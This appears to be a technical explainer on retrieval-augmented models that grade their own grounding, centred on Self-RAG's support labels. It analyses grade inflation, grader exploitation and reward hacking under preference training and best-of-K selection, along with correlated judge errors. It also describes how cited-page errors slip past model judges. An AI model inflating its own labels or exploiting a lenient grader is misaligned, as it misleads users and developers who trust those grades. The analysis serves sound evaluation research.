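# When a retrieval-augmented model grades its own grounding: how training and user trust can detach the grade from the evidence

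## How a generator learns to grade its own support

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, and it makes factual errors where that knowledge is sparse or out of date. Retrieval reduces those errors but doesn't eliminate them, because a model can receive the right passage and still write something the passage doesn't contain.

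Some RAG systems therefore mark each statement to show whether the retrieved passage supports it. A reader can use the mark to decide what to check, and software can use it to choose between candidate answers. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) described a system in which one model, the generator, writes both the answer and the marks, or support labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it among the standard RAG designs. This design is convenient because it doesn't need a separate model to grade the answer, but anyone who uses the labels to pick, reward or imitate answers is relying on grades from the model that wrote them.

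### Support and truth

A passage supports a statement when it contains the information in that statement, even if the information is wrong. Suppose an old guidebook gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, but the bridge opened in 1932. A model that repeats 1931 has made a false statement that the guidebook supports. If the model instead writes 1932 from memory, with the same page as its evidence, the statement is true but unsupported.

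True but unsupported answers are common. Asai and colleagues took questions from two question-answering datasets that several models had answered correctly and checked whether the correct answer appeared in the retrieved passage. It was missing in 18% of cases for Llama2-chat 13B, a general chat model, and in 2% for Self-RAG. String matching is a rough test of support, but the gap is large.

The support label in Self-RAG concerns only the first relation. The team defined it in their instructions to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that supplied the original verdicts, and those instructions forbid using outside knowledge to judge whether a statement is true. Even an accurate "fully supported" label therefore does not mean that the statement is correct.

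### From GPT-4's verdicts to the generator's own label

Self-RAG adds a small set of special tokens, called reflection tokens, to the model's vocabulary. They come in four types.

| Token type | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether a passage would help with the next stretch of text | yes, no, continue with the passage already fetched |
| IsRel | Whether the passage gives useful information for the task | relevant, irrelevant |
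| IsSup | How far the passage supports the text just written | fully supported, partially supported, no support |
| IsUse | Whether the whole response is a helpful answer | 5 (best) down to 1 |

The first three apply to each segment of the answer, which was a sentence in the experiments. IsUse is assigned once, at the end, and is defined without regard to factual accuracy, so a helpful-looking answer can score 5 and be wrong. IsSup is the support label. Its lowest value also covers contradiction, so the generator can use it to flag an error it has just made. In one published output, the generator wrote that a businessman had run the bank Coutts since 2010, then marked the sentence as contradictory because, according to the passage, he had stepped down in 2015.

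Paying people to label every sentence would have cost too much, so the team began with GPT-4. They drew a random sample of existing question-and-answer pairs, wrote a separate instruction for each token type, and collected roughly 4,000 to 20,000 labels per type, including 11,181 for support. The support instruction reserves "fully supported" for cases where the output and part of the evidence are "almost identical". The worked example beneath it applies a looser standard, so the label was somewhat imprecise from the start. The example gives the top mark to a sentence that lists text classification among the uses of word embeddings (numerical representations of words), though the evidence instead names syntactic parsing, sentiment analysis, next-token prediction and analogy detection.

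GPT-4 was expensive to call, and OpenAI could change it at any time, so the team trained a replacement, the critic, by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on GPT-4's labels. The critic predicts which token GPT-4 would have assigned. It is usually correct, but its errors pass on to any model trained on its output.

Next, the critic annotated the generator's future training data, 145,619 input-output pairs. These came from general instruction collections such as Alpaca and ShareGPT and from knowledge-heavy datasets such as Natural Questions and the fact-checking set FEVER. Where the critic predicted that no retrieval was needed, it added only a usefulness score. Otherwise, a search model fetched passages and a program split the answer into sentences. For each sentence that needed evidence, the critic rated how relevant each candidate passage was and how well it supported the sentence.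 The team then inserted one passage and its tokens into the text.

In one training example, the question is when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out. The dataset's answer is only a date, 23 October 2016, and the retrieved passage gives that date for the season's premiere. In the finished example, the retrieval token comes first, followed by the passage, the relevance mark, the date, "fully supported" and a usefulness score of 5.

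The team kept a passage that was relevant and gave full or partial support if there was at least one, and used a random passage only if there was none. This tilts the training data towards favourable labels. The graded sentences also came from existing datasets, so the generator was never trained on labelled samples of its own writing, although that is all it grades once it is in use.

The last step was to train the generator, Llama 2 in its 7B and 13B sizes, on the marked-up text:

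$$
\text{Loss} = -\sum_{(x,\,a,\,r)} \log p_{\text{gen}}(a, r \mid x)
$$

$x$ is the input, $a$ the answer text, $r$ the reflection tokens and $p_{\text{gen}}$ the probability that the generator assigns to them. The sum runs over the marked-up examples, and training minimizes the loss. This is the ordinary language-modelling objective of predicting the next token. The loss excludes the retrieved passages, so the generator takes them as input without learning to generate them. It treats support labels as tokens to predict, just like answer words, and counts the critic's label as the correct prediction.

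After that, the critic is no longer used, and Self-RAG's generator alone supplies the support label at run time. Other designs use a second model at run time. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes REFINER, in which a separate critic sends feedback to the generator until the critic has no more hints to give. Corrective RAG adds an evaluator that grades the retrieved documents before the generator answers, and the system searches the web if the documents look poor.

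A published output shows the result. The question was who wrote *The Lie*, and the generator produced this:

| Part of the output | Content |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | yes |
| Passage fetched | a description of *Lying*, a 2011 essay by Sam Harris |
| IsRel | relevant |
| Answer text | "The author of The Lie is Sam Harris." |
| IsSup | fully supported |
| IsUse | 5 |

The human annotators called the answer plausible but unsupported because the passage describes a different book with a similar title. The model's marks for relevance and support were both wrong. No later training had yet influenced the label, so this was an ordinary mistake, though the format makes it look as if the answer had been verified.

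### Where the risk enters

Self-RAG's training used no reinforcement learning. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) describes it as combining language modelling with "reinforcement learning-based optimization", but the original paper contradicts this. Asai and colleagues contrast their method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a reward model running throughout training. They instead computed the critic's verdicts in advance and wrote them into the training data, which they said reduced the cost of training. The confusion is understandable, because reward models inspired the reflection tokens and the Self-RAG paper's appendix calls the critic a "reward model".

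Next-token training penalizes the generator for writing "fully supported" where the critic wrote "no support", just as it penalizes labels that are harsher than the critic's. This training can pass on the critic's mistakes and the skew in the data, but it doesn't reward favorable grades as such. Any such reward has to come from what people do with the model afterwards, starting with decoding, which can use the labels to rank candidate answers.

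If developers select, reward or imitate a generator's answers because the generator marked them as fully supported, favourable labels can become more common without the answers becoming better supported. Unless an outside check corrects for this, the labels can look better than before while no longer reflecting whether the passage supports the answer. An outside check is a judgement of support by a person, program or model that gains nothing from a favourable verdict.

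*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that self-judgement without objective feedback can let hallucinations accumulate until the model collapses. The paper uses this risk to motivate its own reward, which compares how likely a response is with and without the supporting evidence. The warning makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens or how large it is.

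### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned to imitate examples, developers commonly train it further. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In preference training, a person or an automated process marks one output in a pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and training shifts probability from the rejected output towards the chosen one.

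The common method for pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), due to Rafailov and colleagues. Its loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]
$$

where $x$ is the input (for a RAG model, the question and the passage), $y_w$ the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood beforehand. Each fraction measures how much more likely an output has become since then. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two into a number between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ governs how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls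 as the chosen output gains on the rejected one.

Nothing in the formula refers to evidence. Support affects training only through the choice, made by a person or a system, of which output is $y_w$. If that choice was based on the generator's own label, the generator is trained on its own assessment of its output.

For a self-grading generator, each output also contains two things, an answer $a$ and a label $\ell$, and its log-probability splits accordingly:

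$$
\log \pi_\theta(a, \ell \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(\ell \mid x, a)
$$

The first term is the probability of writing the answer, and the second is the probability of giving that answer its label. DPO acts on the sum, so a rise in the second term lowers the loss as much as an equal rise in the first, even if the developer hopes that the answers will improve and the labels will change to match.

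Grade inflation happens when a generator's labels become more favourable but its answers are no better supported. For example, a generator might mark a half-supported sentence as "partially supported" before training and mark the same sentence as "fully supported" afterwards. One way to measure this is the false-support rate, the share of unsupported statements that the generator marks as fully supported. Grade inflation can raise this rate even on a fixed set of old sentences.

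In grader exploitation, the answer text shifts towards unsupported statements that the grader wrongly passes. The mistake over *The Lie* shows how this could happen. Suppose a generator tends to accept passages about similarly titled books as support. Training that rewards its favourable labels could push it towards confident answers drawn from such passages, because it labels those answers as supported. Its grading of any particular sentence might not change, so a test on old sentences would miss the problem, which would appear only in the new answers. The grading can also shift during the same training run, and each change then makes the other harder to spot.

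### Self-grading in more recent systems

Self-RAG dates from 2023, and its base models are old. Newer systems have adopted its underlying idea but use the grade rather differently.

IBM has tried the idea both with and without a separately trained grader. *Granite RAG 3.0 8b* is an experimental adapter, a small set of trained weights added to an existing model, that returns answer sentences, hallucination flags and citations in one structured output. It is close to Self-RAG in form, and IBM advises against using it in real deployments. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead describes a separate adapter that scores the last response for hallucination. It shares a base model with the library's other adapters, but its own weights are trained specifically for scoring.

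OpenScholar, a system for answering questions about scientific literature, uses self-assessment to revise its answers. The preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024), describes a model that drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft, retrieves more papers and then writes a new version. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced in February that *Nature* had accepted the paper. According to *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), the model writes at most three comments, on matters such as missing content or poor organisation, and a final stage checks citations and adds more where a statement needs them. That stage removes nothing, so a claim that no paper supports would stay in the text, perhaps with a new citation beside it.

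The case nearest to the conditional claim is SelfCite, because there the generator's own score feeds into preference training. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used no written label. They scored a citation by its effect on the generator's own probabilities:

$$
\text{Reward} = \log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E)
$$

Here $s$ is a statement, $C$ the full context and $E$ the sentences that the model cited for $s$. The reward is high when the statement is likely given the cited sentences alone and unlikely given the rest of the context. This measures what the generator relied on, so a statement that misreads a cited sentence can still score well if it depends heavily on that sentence.

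For each statement, the team sampled ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then built preference pairs from about 2,000 documents and questions. In each pair, the rejected output was the original response, and the chosen output was the same response with better-scoring citations. They trained the model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. Because the statements in a pair were identical, the preference could depend only on the citations, which left much less room to exploit the grader than comparing whole answers would have.

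The winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model could have learned to lengthen its citations instead of improving them. To counter this, Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter citations in the rejected responses with random nearby sentences. The average citation still grew from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens after training, but the quality gain seems real. GPT-4o, which had no part in the reward, judged whether the cited text supported each statement, and by its judgments the average citation F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Precision rose on all five datasets, although adding text alone would have tended to lower it.

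## Errors the generator inherits from its critic

Self-RAG's generator learned its support labels from the critic, which had learned them from GPT-4. The generator can therefore inherit mistakes from either model before anyone rewards or selects a favourable label.

### How closely each model matches the one before

Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments by labeling 20 random cases for each token type themselves, under the same instruction. On support, they agreed with GPT-4 in 18 of the 20 cases, or 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 70% to 97%.

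The critic agreed with held-out GPT-4 labels 93.5% of the time on support but only 80.2% of the time on relevance, which also affects the generator's training data.

If the two sets of errors are independent, the chance that both matches hold for a given statement is

$$
0.90 \times 0.935 \approx 0.84
$$

So the critic's support verdict would agree with a person's about 84% of the time. This estimate assumes the two matches are independent, but dropping that assumption could lower it only to 83.5%. The sample of 20 matters far more, because putting the ends of its confidence interval into the same product gives a range of 65% to 91%.

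The estimate also covers only the critic's labels, while users see the generator's. Asai and colleagues don't report how often the two match. If the generator matched the critic as often as the critic matched GPT-4, agreement with a person would fall to about 79%. Even that figure assumes that the generator grades its own writing as well as the critic graded the existing datasets.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error the critic makes. Suppose 10 of 100 test statements are unsupported, and a critic marks 5 of those as fully supported but grades everything else correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, but its false-support rate, the share of unsupported statements it marks as fully supported, is 50%.

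A much larger comparison suggests that the errors do lean toward overstating support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on a similar three-level scale. The answers came from 45 entries to a public evaluation of retrieval systems. Assessors who hadn't seen GPT-4o's label agreed with it on 56% of 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. They chose "no support" 2,338 times, while GPT-4o chose it 1,211 times. Of the pairs that people called unsupported, GPT-4o marked about 17% as fully supported and another 44% as partially supported.

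Human error explains some of that gap. When another person re-judged a sample of the disagreements from this group, the new verdict matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original assessor's 31%. Some assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. The 56% therefore probably understates GPT-4o's accuracy. Even so, 90% agreement on 20 cases, judged by the people who designed the system, looks like an optimistic starting estimate by comparison.

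### The human check of the finished labels

Asai and colleagues also checked the generator's own labels. They sampled 50 outputs from short factual questions and biographies, and annotators judged whether the relevance and support labels were right. The team describes the labels as "mostly aligned" with the annotators' judgments. With 50 samples, even an observed accuracy of 90% would be compatible with a true value from 79% to 96%.

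The annotators also scored whether each answer was plausible and supported. That score excluded answers the model itself had marked as irrelevant or unsupported, so the model's own labels helped determine the sample. Suppose a model marks 10 of 50 answers as unsupported, and people find that 36 of the other 40 are supported. The score is 90%, but as few as 36 of the 50 answers may be supported. The score fairly measures what a user gets after discarding the flagged answers, but not how often the model writes supported ones.

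A check that counts only the labels present will also miss unsupported statements that have no label. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the generator marked its first sentence, on his birth date and profession, as fully supported. It then wrote, in two sentences with no support label, that he was born in Moscow and heads the Russian Guild of Film Producers. Neither claim appears in the passage. The annotators rated the answer only partially supported but judged the labels correct, because the one support label the generator had written was right.

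### A data rule that favours good grades

The team's method of choosing passages for the generator's training data adds another bias. The critic graded up to ten passages for each sentence, and the team preferred those it labeled relevant and supporting. If several passed, the team used the one with the highest retrieval score.

This method is sensible for teaching a model to write from good evidence but worse for teaching it to grade, because the training data includes the "no support" label mainly where every candidate passage has failed. The generator therefore gets fewer examples of unsupported text than it would from randomly chosen passages, and it may learn to predict a favourable label in doubtful cases. The size of this bias depends on the proportions of the three labels in the finished data, which Asai and colleagues do not report.

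The rule also collects the critic's lenient mistakes. Take a sentence that none of its $K$ passages supports, and let $q$ be the chance that the critic wrongly passes any one of them. If those mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passage gets through is

$$
1 - (1 - q)^K
$$

When the search has found no real evidence for a sentence, $q$ is 5% and there are ten passages, the chance that the critic wrongly passes at least one of them is about 40%. Each of these mistakes enters the training data as a correct label. The real figure is probably lower, since a critic's mistakes on passages about the same subject tend to occur together. Because the rule looks for a pass and stops when it finds one, the mistakes it keeps are rarely too harsh.

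### Shared blind spots

The critic and the generator both began as Llama 2 models. If Llama 2 tends to treat two similar titles as the same book, the generator may make that mistake too, and the critic's labels may not have corrected it during training.

Language models make the same errors much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance, and models with the same base architecture agreed about 8 percentage points more often. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the scores of weaker models, especially its close relatives, because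 wrong answers that matched the grader's were marked correct.

Those were tests of knowledge, so the numbers don't carry over to judging support. Thakur and colleagues have more direct evidence. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and a new human judge the pairs on which GPT-4o and the human assessors had disagreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree. On the pairs that assessors had judged from scratch, Llama scored 0.60 against GPT-4o, while the new human judge scored 0.29. The two models, though from different companies, agreed with each other more than the new human judge agreed with either GPT-4o or the first assessor.

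A critic from another company would help only partly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. The dependence is even stronger in Self-RAG because each model learned from the one before, so agreement among the three models is weak evidence that a label is right.

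Asai and colleagues tried a critic with a different base, a 3-billion-parameter FLAN model, but it matched GPT-4's judgments of support only 73.1% of the time. They compared the two critics only on accuracy, so whether a critic from another family would leave the generator with fewer blind spots remains untested.

### Random and systematic errors

How much damage later training could do depends on the kind of errors the grader makes as well as how often it makes them. A random error is unrelated to the text, so the grader might wrongly pass one unsupported sentence and catch the next one like it. A systematic error recurs whenever the text has some feature, such as a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the specific fact the sentence claims.

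Let $s$ be the share of statements that have support, $m$ the chance that the grader wrongly fails a supported statement, and $e$ the chance that it wrongly passes an unsupported one. The share of favourable labels is then

$$
P(\text{favourable}) = s(1 - m) + (1 - s)\,e
$$

If $m$ and $e$ are both 10% for every kind of statement, and half the statements have support, 50% of the labels are favourable. The generator can raise that percentage by changing its answers only if it writes more supported statements. But if $e$ is 60% for one kind of unsupported statement, and the generator switches all its unsupported statements to that kind, favourable labels rise to 75% while the share of statements with support stays at 50%.

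Random errors in the critic's grades can still mislead. Choosing the best-graded of several answers will sometimes select one whose grade is too high by chance, just as the passage rule sometimes selects passages this way. But these errors have no consistent pattern across questions for the generator to learn in training. Imitating the critic even averages some of them out, because a generator that sees many similar cases will tend towards the critic's usual verdict. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, because the critic's usual verdict is itself wrong in those cases.

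Systematic errors can be harsh or lenient. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of model judge made many of the same mistakes when grading against written criteria, and both tended to rate work lower than humans did. Such shared harshness would lower a generator's grades. The error that optimisation can exploit is a lenient one, where the critic passes a recognisable type of unsupported statement.

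### Topical matches and invented reasons

The generator's mistake of crediting *The Lie* to Sam Harris because of a passage about his book *Lying* looks like one of these. The passage describes the right sort of work and gives an author, a subject and nearly the right title, but it is about a different book, so it doesn't support the claim. One example can't establish a pattern, but a study of legal citations has measured a similar error on a large scale.

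Lawyers often cite the exact page of a case that supports their point. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from about 2,000 examples in US court opinions and 750 in legal briefs and corrupted them. The easy version replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, while the hard version changed only the page. Each model received the legal passage and the text of the cited page (or the whole case if the citation gave no page) and had to decide whether the source supported the point.

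All fourteen model configurations caught nearly every wrong case, with rates of 93% to 100%. For wrong pages, the range was 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. These are some of the results for court opinions:

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
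| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

GPT-5 accepted 0.4% of citations to the wrong case and 44.5% of citations to the wrong page of the right case. An unsupported citation was therefore roughly a hundred times as likely to pass if it cited the right case. This error is systematic, so a writer who wanted to get unsupported claims past GPT-5 could exploit it by citing the wrong pages of the right case.

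The explanations that came with the missed errors were often false too. In one example, a court had quoted an earlier decision as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page to one that described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence about context that isn't there. About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses came with a similar rationale, that the page expressly made the point. A reader who checks the rationale instead of the page would become more confident in a bad citation.

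An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong-page citation that contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. In court opinions, the share of wrong pages the models caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also flagged more valid citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made them more sceptical overall rather than more selective. This is true of most of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 is a partial exception. The share of wrong pages it caught rose by 15 points and the share of valid citations it flagged rose by only one, though it still missed nearly half of the errors.

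The exact rates are uncertain. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim. The rates may also differ for encyclopaedia answers, which rely less on analogy than legal argument does, and later models may do better. But Thakur and colleagues saw GPT-4o make related mistakes when grading ordinary web answers. It sometimes gave partial credit to a passage that shared only the theme of a sentence, treated police and security specialists as the same, or missed a claim at the end of a sentence and marked the whole sentence as fully supported.

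### Fixed labels and teacher hacking

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Self-RAG uses it twice. A student can become less accurate even as it gets better at imitating its teacher, which is a different problem from the usual worry that it will imitate the teacher badly.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. Let $p_s^{(k)}$ be the student's distribution over answers after $k$ steps of training, $p_t$ the teacher's and $\rho$ the true one. Teacher hacking occurs when, as $k$ grows,

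$$
d\big(p_s^{(k)}, p_t\big) \text{ decreases while } d\big(p_s^{(k)}, \rho\big) \text{ increases,}
$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two distributions. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student does well on its training data and badly on new data. Here the student also matches the teacher on new data. For Self-RAG, this means that the critic's 93.5% match with GPT-4 on held-out labels couldn't rule the problem out, since that test contains no measure of the truth.

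Nobody can directly measure the distance to the truth with real data, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model, the oracle, as a substitute for the truth. They briefly trained the teacher and the student on the oracle's answers, then trained the student to imitate the teacher for up to 50 passes over the data.

When the teacher's answers came from a fixed set written in advance, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle first fell and then rose. The effect was stronger when the set covered fewer prompts with more answers to each. It didn't appear in the first one to three passes, or when the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training.

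Self-RAG's precomputed labels are a fixed set of this kind. But the team trained the generator for only three passes on varied examples, within the range Tiapkin and colleagues found safe, so teacher hacking is an unlikely explanation for the original model's mistakes. The comparison is loose, because their experiments used small T5 models that learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each word, whereas Self-RAG's generator learns only from the critic's final label. Teacher hacking becomes a more serious concern if developers keep fine-tuning on the same labelled examples.

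Fresh data does not fully solve the problem either. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes a version of it in which the student writes the text and the teacher's predictions on that text guide the student's training. The student began to repeat itself because repetition made the teacher's predictions more like its own. Over training, the share of repetitive outputs on a fixed set of prompts rose from 16.8% to 48%, and in a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the measured gap between the two models by a factor of 63. The gap closed, but the student's reasoning did not improve. If a developer brought back Self-RAG's critic to grade the generator's new answers, the generator's own writing would have labels, but training could then change the text that the critic grades.

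## Choosing among answers by their own support labels

A system puts optimization pressure on a generator's support labels, even without further training, when it writes several answers and prefers the ones the generator grades well. Self-RAG does this by default whenever it retrieves.

### Self-RAG's segment score

When the generator calls for evidence, the search returns five passages by default, and ten for biographies and open-domain questions. The generator writes one continuation for each passage, usually a single sentence, and grades it. Asai and colleagues score each continuation with

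$$
f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\,s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\,s_{\text{use}}
$$

where $x$ is the input, $d$ the passage, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far and $y_t$ the new segment. The first term is the probability of the text itself. The others are scores for relevance, support and usefulness, with default weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The support score is

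$$
s_{\text{sup}} = \frac{p(\text{fully}) + 0.5\,p(\text{partially})}{p(\text{fully}) + p(\text{partially}) + p(\text{no support})}
$$

The score is calculated from the probabilities that the generator gives to its three support labels, so it depends on the generator's confidence as well as on the label it writes. A segment certain to get "partially supported" scores 0.5, and so does one with even odds of "fully supported" and "no support".

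Suppose one sentence has a text probability of 0.30, a relevance score of 0.95 and a support score of 0.65, while another has 0.25, 0.90 and 0.94. If they are equally useful, the second scores higher, with a total of 2.09 against 1.90. Without the support score, the first would score higher, with 1.25 against 1.15.

The system keeps the two best partial answers at each step (a beam width of 2), extends both, and returns the best complete answer. A generous grade on an early sentence can therefore affect which text the later sentences build on.

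Asai and colleagues also give developers the option of a hard filter, which discards any segment that the generator marks as "no support", however well it scores otherwise. Their "hard constraints" experiment concerns the decision to retrieve, so it doesn't show how well the filter works.

### What selection gains

The support label does carry useful information. Asai and colleagues tested its effect on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers with citations. ASQA's official metrics do not use the generator's labels. When they raised the support weight for their 7B model, citation precision rose, meaning that the cited passages supported the claims more often. When they removed the support score from the ranking, the ASQA results got worse. The second test was small, using a model trained on 50,000 examples and a sample of 150 questions, but it agrees with the first.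 Working from several passages also beat using only the top one, on both ASQA and PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects.

The higher support weight lowered the fluency score, MAUVE. Asai and colleagues explain that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support. Ranking by support may therefore favour short sentences that stay close to the passage, which improves support but may give the reader a less complete answer. Even with this ranking, the 7B model's citation precision on ASQA was 66.9%, so about a third of its citations failed the test.

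These averages mix questions that have good evidence with questions that have none. Selection can help a lot, but only when at least one candidate answer is supported.

### When no passage supports any answer

When the search finds nothing useful, every candidate is unsupported and the generator should mark them all "no support". If its false-support rate is 20% and its errors are independent, the chance that it marks at least one of $K$ candidates as fully supported is $1 - (1 - 0.2)^K$, the same formula used earlier for the critic's passages. That chance is 20% for one candidate, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The 20% is only an illustration, since Asai and colleagues don't report the real rate, but Self-RAG does use five and ten passages.

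The hard filter makes this worse because it removes the candidates with correct labels and keeps the mislabeled one. The ordinary score also counts text probability and relevance, so the mislabeled candidate doesn't always win, but its label can add as much as a full point. With either method, the reader sees only the winner and can't tell that nine other candidates failed. For multiple-choice and fact-checking questions, Asai and colleagues combine the scores for each answer option instead of taking the single best candidate, which should reduce the effect of one mistaken label.

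The calculation extends to questions where some candidates do have support. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of ending up with a correct answer when a system picks at random among the candidates its grader accepts. In the earlier notation ($s$ for the share with support, $m$ for wrong fails and $e$ for wrong passes), with $P$ for the overall share of favourable labels, it is

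$$
P(\text{supported answer chosen}) = \frac{s(1-m)}{P}\,\big(1 - (1-P)^K\big)
$$

The first factor, the chance that a passing answer really has support, doesn't depend on $K$. The second, the chance that at least one answer passes, grows with $K$. Extra candidates therefore make the system more likely to find an answer to show, but they don't make that answer more trustworthy.

Across a mixed set of questions, adding candidates can make a "fully supported" label less trustworthy. Suppose half the questions have no supporting passage, while on the other half 60% of the candidates are supported, with $m$ at 10% and $e$ at 20%. With one candidate per question, 34% of the answers marked fully supported are unsupported. With ten candidates the figure rises to 54%, because nearly every question without a supporting passage now yields an answer marked fully supported. The individual labels are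 as accurate as before, so a test that checks them one at a time would miss the change.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made the same argument about resampling programs until one passes its unit tests. Resampling can't lower the chance that a bad program passes the tests, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing power is used. When they accounted for the harm from wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

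A pass is also weaker evidence when it comes after many failures, since the failures suggest that good answers to that question are rare. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped maths problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both a passing and a failing answer, then had human experts recheck a sample of the passes.

| Who rechecked the passing answers | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
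|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% wrong | 35.0% wrong | 49.0% wrong |
| DS-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% wrong | 18.4% wrong | 24.4% wrong |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% wrong | 9.5% wrong | 12.6% wrong |

The experts judged almost half the passes on the hardest group to be false. The rate of false passes also rose when the two language models did the checking, but they found far fewer of the errors, so a developer who used either model to audit the chosen answers would have underestimated the problem.

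### Correlated errors

The grades probably aren't independent here either, because a single generator grades all the candidates and their passages come from the same search. A generator that confuses *The Lie* with *Lying* could pass every answer drawn from pages about the wrong book.

Iyengar handles this by letting the grader's false-pass rate follow a beta distribution across tasks. Here is the same idea applied to the example, with the average false-support rate held at 20%. The correlation is between the errors on two candidates for the same question.

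| Correlation between errors | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 0.17 | 20% | 56% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 39% | 46% |
| 1 (all pass or all fail) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlation lowers the overall chance, so 89% is the high end for ten candidates. But the remaining errors are concentrated in particular questions, where the generator passes most of the unsupported candidates. Using fewer candidates or adding a second judge with the same weakness helps little on those questions.

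Iyengar found many such shared errors. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and left final accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same step cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and improved the final answers. A developer needs some answers of known quality to tell whether repeated grading will help.

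Unlike these accept-or-reject schemes, Self-RAG's default ranking picks the candidate with the highest score. With many candidates, the result depends on how often the top scores are right, which average accuracy may not reveal. Iyengar tested this with a combined score from Weaver, an ensemble of weak graders. Picking the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single judge call. For Self-RAG, the published results don't show whether the support labels the generator is most confident in are also its most accurate.

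### An experiment on code

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a model picks among its own answers without any additional training. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The same model then judged all 1,920 programs, seeing only the problem and the code. Zhou ran hidden unit tests on every program and compared the share of selected programs that the judge passed with the share that passed the tests.

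| | One candidate | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged pass rate (real rate plus gap) | about 0.47 | about 0.88 |
| Real pass rate | 0.27 | 0.29 |
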